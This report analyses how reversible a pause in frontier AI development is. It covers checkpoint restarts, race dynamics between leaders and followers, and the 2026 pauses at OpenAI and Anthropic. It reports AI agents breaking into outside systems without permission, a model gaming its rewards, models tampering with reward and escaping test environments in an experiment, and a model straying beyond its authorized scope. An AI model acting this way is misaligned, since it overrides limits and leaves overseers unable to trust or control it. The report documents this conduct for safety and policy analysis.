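# Hidden irreversibilities of pausing a frontier AI development program

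## What it means to pause an AI program and to undo the pause

A frontier AI program is the staff, chips, data, code, money and permissions an organization uses to train the most capable AI models. A pause is a deliberate stop, meant to be temporary, to some or all of the program's training or use of models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, each paused parts of their work in 2026, and several research groups have drafted rules that would let a government project or a group of states order such a stop. Some of these drafts make stopping much easier than going ahead, on the grounds that nobody can recall a released model, whereas a developer can restart a paused program. The claim about release has strong support, but whether a developer can restart a program depends on how much of it has stopped and what the organization needs to begin again.

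### What a program needs

The most visible input is compute, which is the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a single cluster of a few GPUs.

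Although the industry is large, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, says relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. There are so few that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without being noticed. Their work accumulates as data, code and saved model states. The core of a saved state is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights take up little storage, about one terabyte for the top open models by Barnett's figure.

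Plans for programs that do not exist yet show most clearly how a program depends on money and legal permission that other people control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a joint project, led by the United States and a few allies, to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. Members would buy equity in stages, so that each sale could finance the next training runs. On current trends, the largest run would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Members would also ban frontier training outside the project, so the project would depend on legal permission as well as staged funding.

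### How much stops, and who stops

The word "pause" covers very different acts. Researchers and activists who debated an AI pause in 2023 could not agree on what they meant by it, according to *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the debate. Sorting pauses by scope removes much of the confusion.

| Scope of the pause | What stops | What can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training run held | A single run, at a saved state | Other runs, research, all use of existing models |
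| All frontier training stopped | Every run aimed at a more capable model | Use of existing models by customers and staff |
| Training and internal use stopped | Those runs, and the developer's own use of its strongest models | Service to customers, work with weaker models |
| Whole program closed | Training, inference and research | Storage of files and equipment |

Pausing a single training run is technically simple. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a design for a hypothetical US government program, calls the process "uncomplicated" and expects most of the delay to come from obtaining permissions. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) centers on stopping all frontier training. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous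 research, while people could continue using current AI applications.

A pause might also stop internal use of models. As Barnett points out, a model that can do AI research may speed up progress through inference alone, and a ban on training would not prevent this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats training, post-training (the further tuning of a model after its main run) and inference as separate activities that an authority may need to restrict. Closing everything is the bluntest option, and it counts as a pause only while the organization still intends to reopen. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check, which means losing the economic benefits of inference too.

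The number of developers that stop matters as much as the scope. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer is far enough ahead to slow down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it stops even though rivals will pass it. A developer can do either alone, whereas collective restraint requires several developers to slow down together, through an agreement or under a regulator.

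*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares unilateral and mutual pauses in a model of a leader and a follower. A leader that pauses alone, at the best moment, has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Doubling the assumed length of a full-speed AI takeoff, from 18 to 36 months, only changes that figure to 11.9 months. If both sides pause, the follower does not overtake the leader, but the gap still narrows because, in the model, part of the leader's advantage diffuses to the follower every month. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months after 24 months of compliance. Nobody has observed such a pause, so the reliability of these numbers depends on the assumed rate of diffusion, about 10.6 percent of the gap a month.

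### The asymmetry argument

The case for making a halt easier than a release runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them.
2. A developer can resume a stopped run from a saved state.
3. Therefore a vote to halt should need less support than a vote to release.

The sources agree that there is no way to recall every copy of released weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody rehosted or kept on a local disk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer see what people do with the copies.

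That claim applies to weights, however, not to every launch. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out, and it loses that control only over copies that others have downloaded. Withdrawing the model does not undo harm that users have already done with it.

Barnett places the point of no return earlier, before any release. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and leaves many saved versions, and nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all. If he is right, letting a dangerous run go ahead may be irreversible. Hastings-Woodhouse seems to take a similar view, since she lists resuming training after a pause among the consequential and potentially irreversible decisions.

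The claim about stopped runs depends on the checkpoint, a file that holds the complete state of training. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training runs, describes a checkpoint as storing the weights, the settings of the random number generator and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer state, which makes up most of the file, as essential for restarting a run successfully.

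Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, gives the reason why a gap between two sessions does no damage. In the simplest case training repeats two steps:

$$v_n = \beta v_{n-1} + g_n$$

$$w_n = w_{n-1} - \alpha_n v_n$$

Here $n$ counts the steps, $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient computed from the current batch, $v$ for a running memory of earlier gradients, $\beta$ for the share of that memory kept at each step, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule does not depend on the calendar date, so as long as the schedule for $\alpha$ counts hours of training rather than clock time, the next step after a pause uses the same rule and the same values as it would have without the pause.

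Mitra tested this by interrupting the training of a small GPT-2-type language model. With its full state restored, the model matched an uninterrupted run exactly. When he discarded the optimizer state, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from about 24.9 by 0.76 with frequent short gaps and by 0.32 with longer ones. Restoring everything also worked best when he trained an image classifier on data that drifted between sessions. His models were tiny by frontier standards, and his longer gaps lasted around half an hour.

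Large training runs, however, routinely stop and restart. *MoFa* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, and checkpoints are the standard way to recover from them. It is fair to conclude that a developer can resume a run, but the chips and engineers were still in place after each of those failures.

Several proposals reach the same conclusion about votes, or a similar one. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff may halt a run through one designated contact, and longer pauses need increasingly senior approval. A supermajority of the board must agree before a model passes a checkpoint, which here means a review stage such as the start of training or the first internal use. In general, she would require a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions and a supermajority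 for potentially irreversible ones. Forethought would require two-thirds of the votes, plus two-thirds of the founding members, to deploy a model or release its weights, while the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The switches are meant to prevent a US takeover of the project, so they are weaker evidence of the same reasoning. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, the governing council acts by unanimity, but in an emergency one official can change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

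A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is if one grants its premises. Let $p$ be the probability that going ahead would cause a permanent loss of size $L$, which a halt would avert, and let $C$ be the cost of a halt that turns out to be needless. Halting is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a mistaken release would do a thousand times as much harm as a needless halt, a probability of danger of about 0.1 percent is enough to justify halting. A board that waits until most of its members believe in the danger therefore waits far too long, and one worried engineer with good evidence may be reason enough to stop. Unlike a mistaken release, a mistaken halt can also be undone, since the board can meet the next morning and lift it.

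Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that organizations tend to favor whoever gives the less alarming assessment, and that a low bar for halting offsets this. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse the low bar, so she would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. That keeps the damage small by limiting unapproved pauses to an hour.

The premise under test, that a paused program can easily regain its former ability and standing, therefore depends on $C$ being small. The experiments and the Llama 3 record show that $C$ is small when a run stops and the rest of the program stays as it was. The premise requires $C$ to be small when a whole program stops, perhaps for months, and a saved file is not evidence of that. Carlsmith says explicitly that slow-downs which people can start and then "unblock" without significant side effects belong to an idealized world, far from the real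 one. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility once safety is assured among the things to consider when designing a halt, which implies that it is not automatic.

### Three grades of irreversibility

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI development into three grades of reversibility. He rates subverted chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of chips beyond tracking as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The losses from a pause can be graded on a similar scale, based on what happens when work resumes.

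When a pause ends, a developer can restore some things at once, such as the saved model state. Others take money or time to restore. If a research team has scattered, the developer must hire and train a new one, and whatever this adds to normal running costs is part of the restart cost. Some losses are permanent. If a rival reaches a capability during the pause, a developer that would otherwise have reached it first can no longer be first. A loss that can be reversed with money or time counts as an irreversibility only where the expense or delay matters to the decision, so the same loss can matter more to one organization than to another. Three months spent rebuilding a team may be trivial under a treaty meant to last decades but ruinous for a company with a three-month lead.

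A developer can preserve a model through a pause by saving its files, but this does not preserve its competitive position, which also depends on its rival's progress. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and pauses alone for four. Its model is as capable as before, but its lead has shrunk to two months. If it then works at the same speed as its rival, its lead stays at two months. If it works 20 percent faster, it needs 20 months to regain the four it lost. The loss is smaller if the rival also pauses or has setbacks of its own.

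A pause can do lasting damage in five ways: rivals take the lead, idle chips lose value while fixed bills continue, staff leave, the organization loses the knowledge needed to do the work, and investors or authorities withdraw the funding and permission that a restart would need.

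## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work on new models in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. Both companies acted after their AI agents, during training or testing, got into outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize a reward (Fortune, 2026). Both companies have since restarted most of what they stopped, so their experience is direct but limited evidence of how well a frontier developer recovers from a pause.

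### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Right after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

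In the same post, dated August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not give the start and end dates. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI was also holding back Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its safety framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

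The hold on OpenAI's largest planned RL run lasted longer than the two-week pause. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). When that was published on September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It is unclear how far the large run had got before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had barely begun, the hold only postponed its start and would be poor evidence about resuming work in progress.

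### OpenAI's September pause

Reports disagree about the date of the September incident. A Reuters brief by Singh gives September 2, but OpenAI's own account implies September 20. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an October 23 post in which OpenAI says it resumed work on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began. A pause that began on September 2 would have lasted 29 days. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, which draws on OpenAI's September report, also gives September 20.

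OpenAI stopped the affected training run first. According to the report quoted by IANS, it "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The wider pause therefore probably lasted somewhat less than 11 days. Unlike the August pause, it included OpenAI's own use of its strongest models. Customers probably kept their access, since OpenAI described what resumed on October 1 as RL training and internal inference.

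OpenAI did not resume everything as before. It dropped the model involved in the incident, and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that it planned a new run with further alignment measures and tests. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored web pages, and will not give them live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet, so this restriction may not hinder it much.

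### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused a narrower set of activities. An RL environment is a practice task with a means of scoring it. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models and, briefly, its own. By August 31, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the cybersecurity evaluations and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated classifier, a program that flags suspicious behavior. Anthropic did not give start or end dates for the RL pause.

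Anthropic had also interrupted its work twice in late winter and spring, before any of these incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards. Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments and resumed training. Mitra had tested this method only on tiny models, but Anthropic relied on it for one of its main models.

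In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its active training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It did not say whether any training runs also stopped. The freeze was closer to a partial pause than a full halt in development.

### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published the total cost of any of its pauses. What they and the press did disclose is sparse:

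| Pause | Models delayed or dropped | Staff moved | Money or compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July and August | Parts of Astra's development and its release, by an undisclosed length of time | Resources shifted toward safety, no numbers given | "Great cost", no figure given |
| OpenAI, September | The model from the affected run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, summer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

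Astra is the clearest case of a delayed model. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI released the model on September 3, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after news of the planned delay, so the delay lasted about four weeks at most. Outsiders cannot tell how much shorter it was because OpenAI had not published an original release date.

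OpenAI also called off the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The reported reason is the model's behavior, so the cancellation was not an effect of the September pause, even though the news came during the pause.

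The few figures in circulation don't measure the cost of the pause. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that estimate does not cover idle chips or delayed research. OpenAI attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the work of meeting its new security standards, which it would have had to do even without a two-week pause.

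Those standards may end up costing more than the stop did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, work that needed 1 unit of compute now needs 1.2, so the developer gets through about 17 percent less of it each day. The time until this adds up to two weeks of lost work is

$$\frac{14}{1 - 1/1.2} = 84 \text{ days}$$

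This exaggerates the effect on the whole program, since OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. But within three months, a permanent safeguard's total effect on the monitored work would exceed that of the two-week pause.

There is also little information about staff. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety, but the company did not say how many people moved. Anthropic reported redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to a separate security effort that it began in April. It also moved some researchers out of model training and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. A company can evidently reassign people for a couple of months and then put them back, at least when they stay on its payroll. Neither company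 reported departures caused by its pauses.

Rivals kept launching models. OpenAI released Astra when Anthropic had just resumed most of its RL. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (Reuters) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (9to5Google). Developers test a model after they finish training it, so a September launch mostly reflects work from before the rival paused, and doesn't show that the pause helped the launching company gain ground. Any effect of a pause on the paused company's position would show up in that company's next models, some months later.

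### The safeguards the companies added

During the summer, OpenAI separated its research jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

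OpenAI attributed the September incident to a gap in its network restrictions, which it had spent part of the summer tightening. According to Mediafax, the monitoring detected the problem after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. The detection worked roughly as intended, but OpenAI was slow to decide to stop, and it later revised its procedures.

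OpenAI then used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it restarted training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many companies use, so other users of the tool also benefited. Earlier that year, in a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

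It is harder to credit the pauses with making models better behaved. OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. An agent in the test faces a very hard task and can either work on it or try to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra did in none. But OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, so a few extra weeks can explain only part of the difference, if any.

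OpenAI has also described resuming use of an internal model built for long tasks after a pause. The company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had acted against its users' intentions, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The test is modest because OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself, but it does check the specific failure that led to the pause.

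During its summer pause, Anthropic built a classifier for its higher-risk RL environments and added it to them before resuming. The April freeze led to a broader clean-up. Anthropic flagged faults, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using in training, and reinstated those environments only once they were fixed.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to think such repairs matter. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment does not show how much harm the freeze prevented, because Anthropic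 did not train otherwise identical models with and without the repairs.

### Weeks and years

All of these pauses were short and partial. Of OpenAI's two pauses of known length, one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Anthropic's lasted several weeks. Neither company closed its whole program, and both kept selling access to their models, so they still had revenue to pay their staff and other uses for at least some of their chips. As far as anyone has reported, the same engineers who stopped the training runs restarted them.

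Under those conditions, a developer can undo a pause of a few weeks, except for the lost time, and the asymmetry argument is well supported for such a pause. The evidence does not cover a year-long pause, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has paused for close to that long.

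## Losing the lead to a rival

While one developer pauses, its rivals keep working, and their gains remain after it resumes. The simplest estimate subtracts the length of the pause from the developer's lead, so a developer with a four-month lead that pauses alone for three months returns with a one-month lead.

Much of the public debate assumes that a pause can safely last almost as long as the lead over rivals. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, and puts the right length for a pause at "1.9999 years". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets a similar limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

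Most AI developers learn from whoever is ahead. They read the leader's papers, study its products, hire its staff and train their own models on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. When the leader stops producing anything new, they have less and less left to learn from it. Subtracting the length of a pause from the leader's lead therefore works only for a rival that learns nothing from the leader.

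### How a follower catches a halted leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models a leader and a follower, which can stand for two countries. The follower advances in two ways:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here $G$ is the capability gap between the two, $a$ is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion.

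Suppose the leader halts when it is 100 points ahead of the follower. Each month, the follower gains 5 points from its own research and closes 20 percent of the remaining gap through diffusion, so it starts at 25 points a month. If the leader had been advancing at that same rate, it was four months ahead when it halted.

| Months after the halt | Gap by subtraction | Gap with diffusion | Follower's speed, points a month |
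| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 75 | 77 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 59 | 17 |
| 3 | 25 | 44 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 31 | 11 |
| 8 | 0 | about 0 | 5 |

Each month the follower has less left to copy, until it is working almost entirely on its own research. The time it needs to catch up from an initial gap $G_0$ is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

which comes to about eight months here, twice the lead. After a three-month pause the leader still has 44 percent of its original gap, where subtraction leaves it with 25 percent.

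Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and as models help with the work. It assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026 after "the better part of a week" of work. For both figures to hold, the follower must draw 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would require 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

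These numbers therefore all describe a scenario. They come from a working paper by one author, who used AI software to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output himself. The mechanism is more credible than any specific number of months, because it requires only that followers learn from leaders and that they can learn only a limited amount from a leader that has paused.

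The result changes a great deal when the follower relies more on its own research. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies the rest:

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Follower's research capacity relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 |

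A follower that keeps pace without help from the leader needs exactly six months to catch up, which matches simple subtraction. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when covering the same ground half a year earlier. Subtraction therefore overstates how long a leader can pause before such a rival catches up.

Slowing down protects a lead much better than stopping does. In the 12-month scenario, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps about 0.9 percent of its compute on capability research, although the leader's margin can shrink to almost nothing. At 0.5 percent, the follower can pass the leader after about 20 months.

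### Whether the lead comes back

Suppose the leader in the 100-point example resumes after three months, when the gap is 44 points, and works at its old speed of 25 points a month. The follower has less to learn from the leader than before, so it gains only about 14 points a month at first. In the simple version of Gan's equations, the gap widens to 69 points three months after the leader resumes and to 83 after six. The follower keeps everything it gained, but most of the lead returns because the leader still does research faster.

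A rival that makes all 25 points a month through its own research is a much more serious threat. A three-month pause cuts the gap to 25 points. If the lead came only from starting earlier, the gap stays there as long as the two work at the same speed. How much of a lead returns therefore depends on why the leader was ahead. A leader with better chips or research skill can rebuild its lead, provided that advantage survives the pause.

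Gan also simulates an extreme case, in which the leader stands still for 36 months while the follower works at full speed. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This happens because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at equal capability, and the leader's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. In this simulation, the leader learns nothing from the follower, which seems too pessimistic. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so an American developer that fell behind could study those models.

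Even a temporary loss of the lead can do permanent harm. While ahead, the rival might attack the paused side's computer systems, for instance, or win customers who never return.

A company that pauses alone is in a weaker position than a country with a large advantage in chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had launches within four weeks in September, which suggests that the leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, though launch dates are a crude guide to capability. All of them do their own frontier research. OpenAI's 11-day pause probably set it back about 11 days against these rivals. A six-month pause could drop it from the leading group, and resuming at its former speed would not be enough to catch up.

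### When both sides pause

Gan assumes that in a mutual pause, each side halts its capability research and stops adopting advances from outside, while safety research continues. The capability gap between them then stays fixed for as long as both comply, because neither side advances through its own research or through diffusion.

The leader could lose its lead if a follower cheats. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower starts a secret program, the more chips it has and the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret program would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found out.

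As this window shrinks, the two sides have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. If the window halves, the required rate of monitoring doubles. In Gan's main example, both governments find the agreement worth its cost until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the two sides never sign. The exact dates deserve little weight, because Gan had no evidence for the value he assumed each government places on survival and control.

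The main example also assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it discovers the cheating. If restarting takes one month, the last date at which the agreement is worthwhile moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, that date moves to month 10.9. A slow restart therefore harms the agreement as well as the developer, because a rival has less to fear from a leader that is slow to restart.

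An agreement between near equals is harder still. A follower six months behind the leader, with as much compute, would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and only 1.2 months after two years. At the baseline cost of monitoring, they would never reach an agreement. If the two sides start with equal capability, a secret program puts the cheater ahead at once, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive.

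### How far rivals trail

Published estimates put China's best models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a similar estimate of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI, based on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed also cites Mozilla's estimate that open models trail by three to six months, and warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen China's lag to nine months.

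The race looks much closer on other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October. Even that figure is compatible with a six-month lag, because a difference of a few points in test scores can represent half a year of work if scores are rising slowly or the test is nearly too easy.

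A lag of six and a half months is close to what Gan assumes, but it doesn't confirm the 12-month catch-up time. All of these estimates compare a follower with a leader that is still advancing. Nobody has measured how long a follower takes to catch up with a leader that has paused, because no frontier developer has paused for long enough.

The difference in compute offers a rough check. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to an estimate from 80,000 Hours. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with one sixteenth of the compute has a quarter (0.25) of the research capacity if it devotes the same share to research. That is much more than the 0.13 in the main scenario and close to the 0.27 in the row where the follower needs 9.1 months. By this estimate, China would catch a halted United States in a little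 over nine months. The calculation uses national totals, which may be a poor guide to how much compute the leading developers have available for research.

How long a lead lasts also depends on how much followers learn from the leader. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation lets followers recover roughly half of it. If that's right, protecting models from copying would do a lot to preserve a lead. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Neither figure accounts for the measure's cost or feasibility.

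China's position could change, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", which begins with catching up in chip production. If that succeeds, China will need less help from American models and will be more like the equal rival that catches up in 4.4 months.

### Spending the lead or protecting it

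Many people who favor a pause see a lead as time to work on safety. In the 2023 debate, supporters of a "surgical pause" wanted the leading developers to stop shortly before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Development would then resume before a rival caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce those risks if developers used it for work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He proposes slower progress rather than a halt.

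Gan's scenario suggests that what the leader does during a pause matters as much as the pause itself. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the probability falls to 29 percent. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers during those 12 months, the probability is still 71 percent and the follower overtakes it. These figures are based on a 75 percent risk of AI takeover at full speed, which the AI Futures Project gave only "for the sake of example".

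Another assumption is that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its program. If the follower's program also stays dangerous until it is finished, the 12-month safety pause lowers the probability only from 99 percent to 94 percent. Someone who expects the greatest danger to come from the rival therefore has reason to doubt that a unilateral pause adds much safety.

People who want to protect the lead worry about how a rival would probably use it. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, describes the main task for democracies as avoiding "squandering our advantage". *The Free World Must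 Prevail*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, argues that two sides in a tight race would both abandon caution, so a country that gives up its lead early may have no time for safety work when it needs it most.

A rival may also speed up because the leader has paused. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whose list of objections Astral Codex Ten quotes, expects governments outside a pause to invest more to try to leap ahead. As they catch up, political pressure would build to end the pause quickly, making a gradual, careful restart difficult. In Gan's model, the follower's research program does not respond to the leader's decision to stop.

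But a slowdown in the United States could slow China too. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, Amodei's limit is too strict, and American companies could slow down by somewhat more than their measured lead before China passed them. Qian adds that China's abundant electricity would not help it much during a slowdown, because it is short of advanced chips.

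In Gan's scenario, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three of the 18 months. A three-month pause near the end would therefore forgo far more progress than one at the beginning. Supporters of a surgical pause also expect safety research to be most productive at that late stage, so on their view a pause would help safety most when losing the lead could do the most damage.

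Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States would need before it could pause. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without a number agreed in advance, "get ahead first" can justify putting off a pause however far ahead the country gets.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

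The condition is reasonable in that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little to reduce the danger if a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model. But it also releases Anthropic from its commitment in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Developers behind the front-runner have no lead, and when several companies launch comparable models within a month, the front-runner may not have a significant one either. If every developer adopted the same rule, a close race could leave none of them obliged to stop, however dangerous their models became.

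Anthropic did stop some of its training that summer, so the new policy does not rule out short, partial pauses. For a longer slowdown, Amodei looks to an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress. Parts of that agreement would need government support to be legal. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

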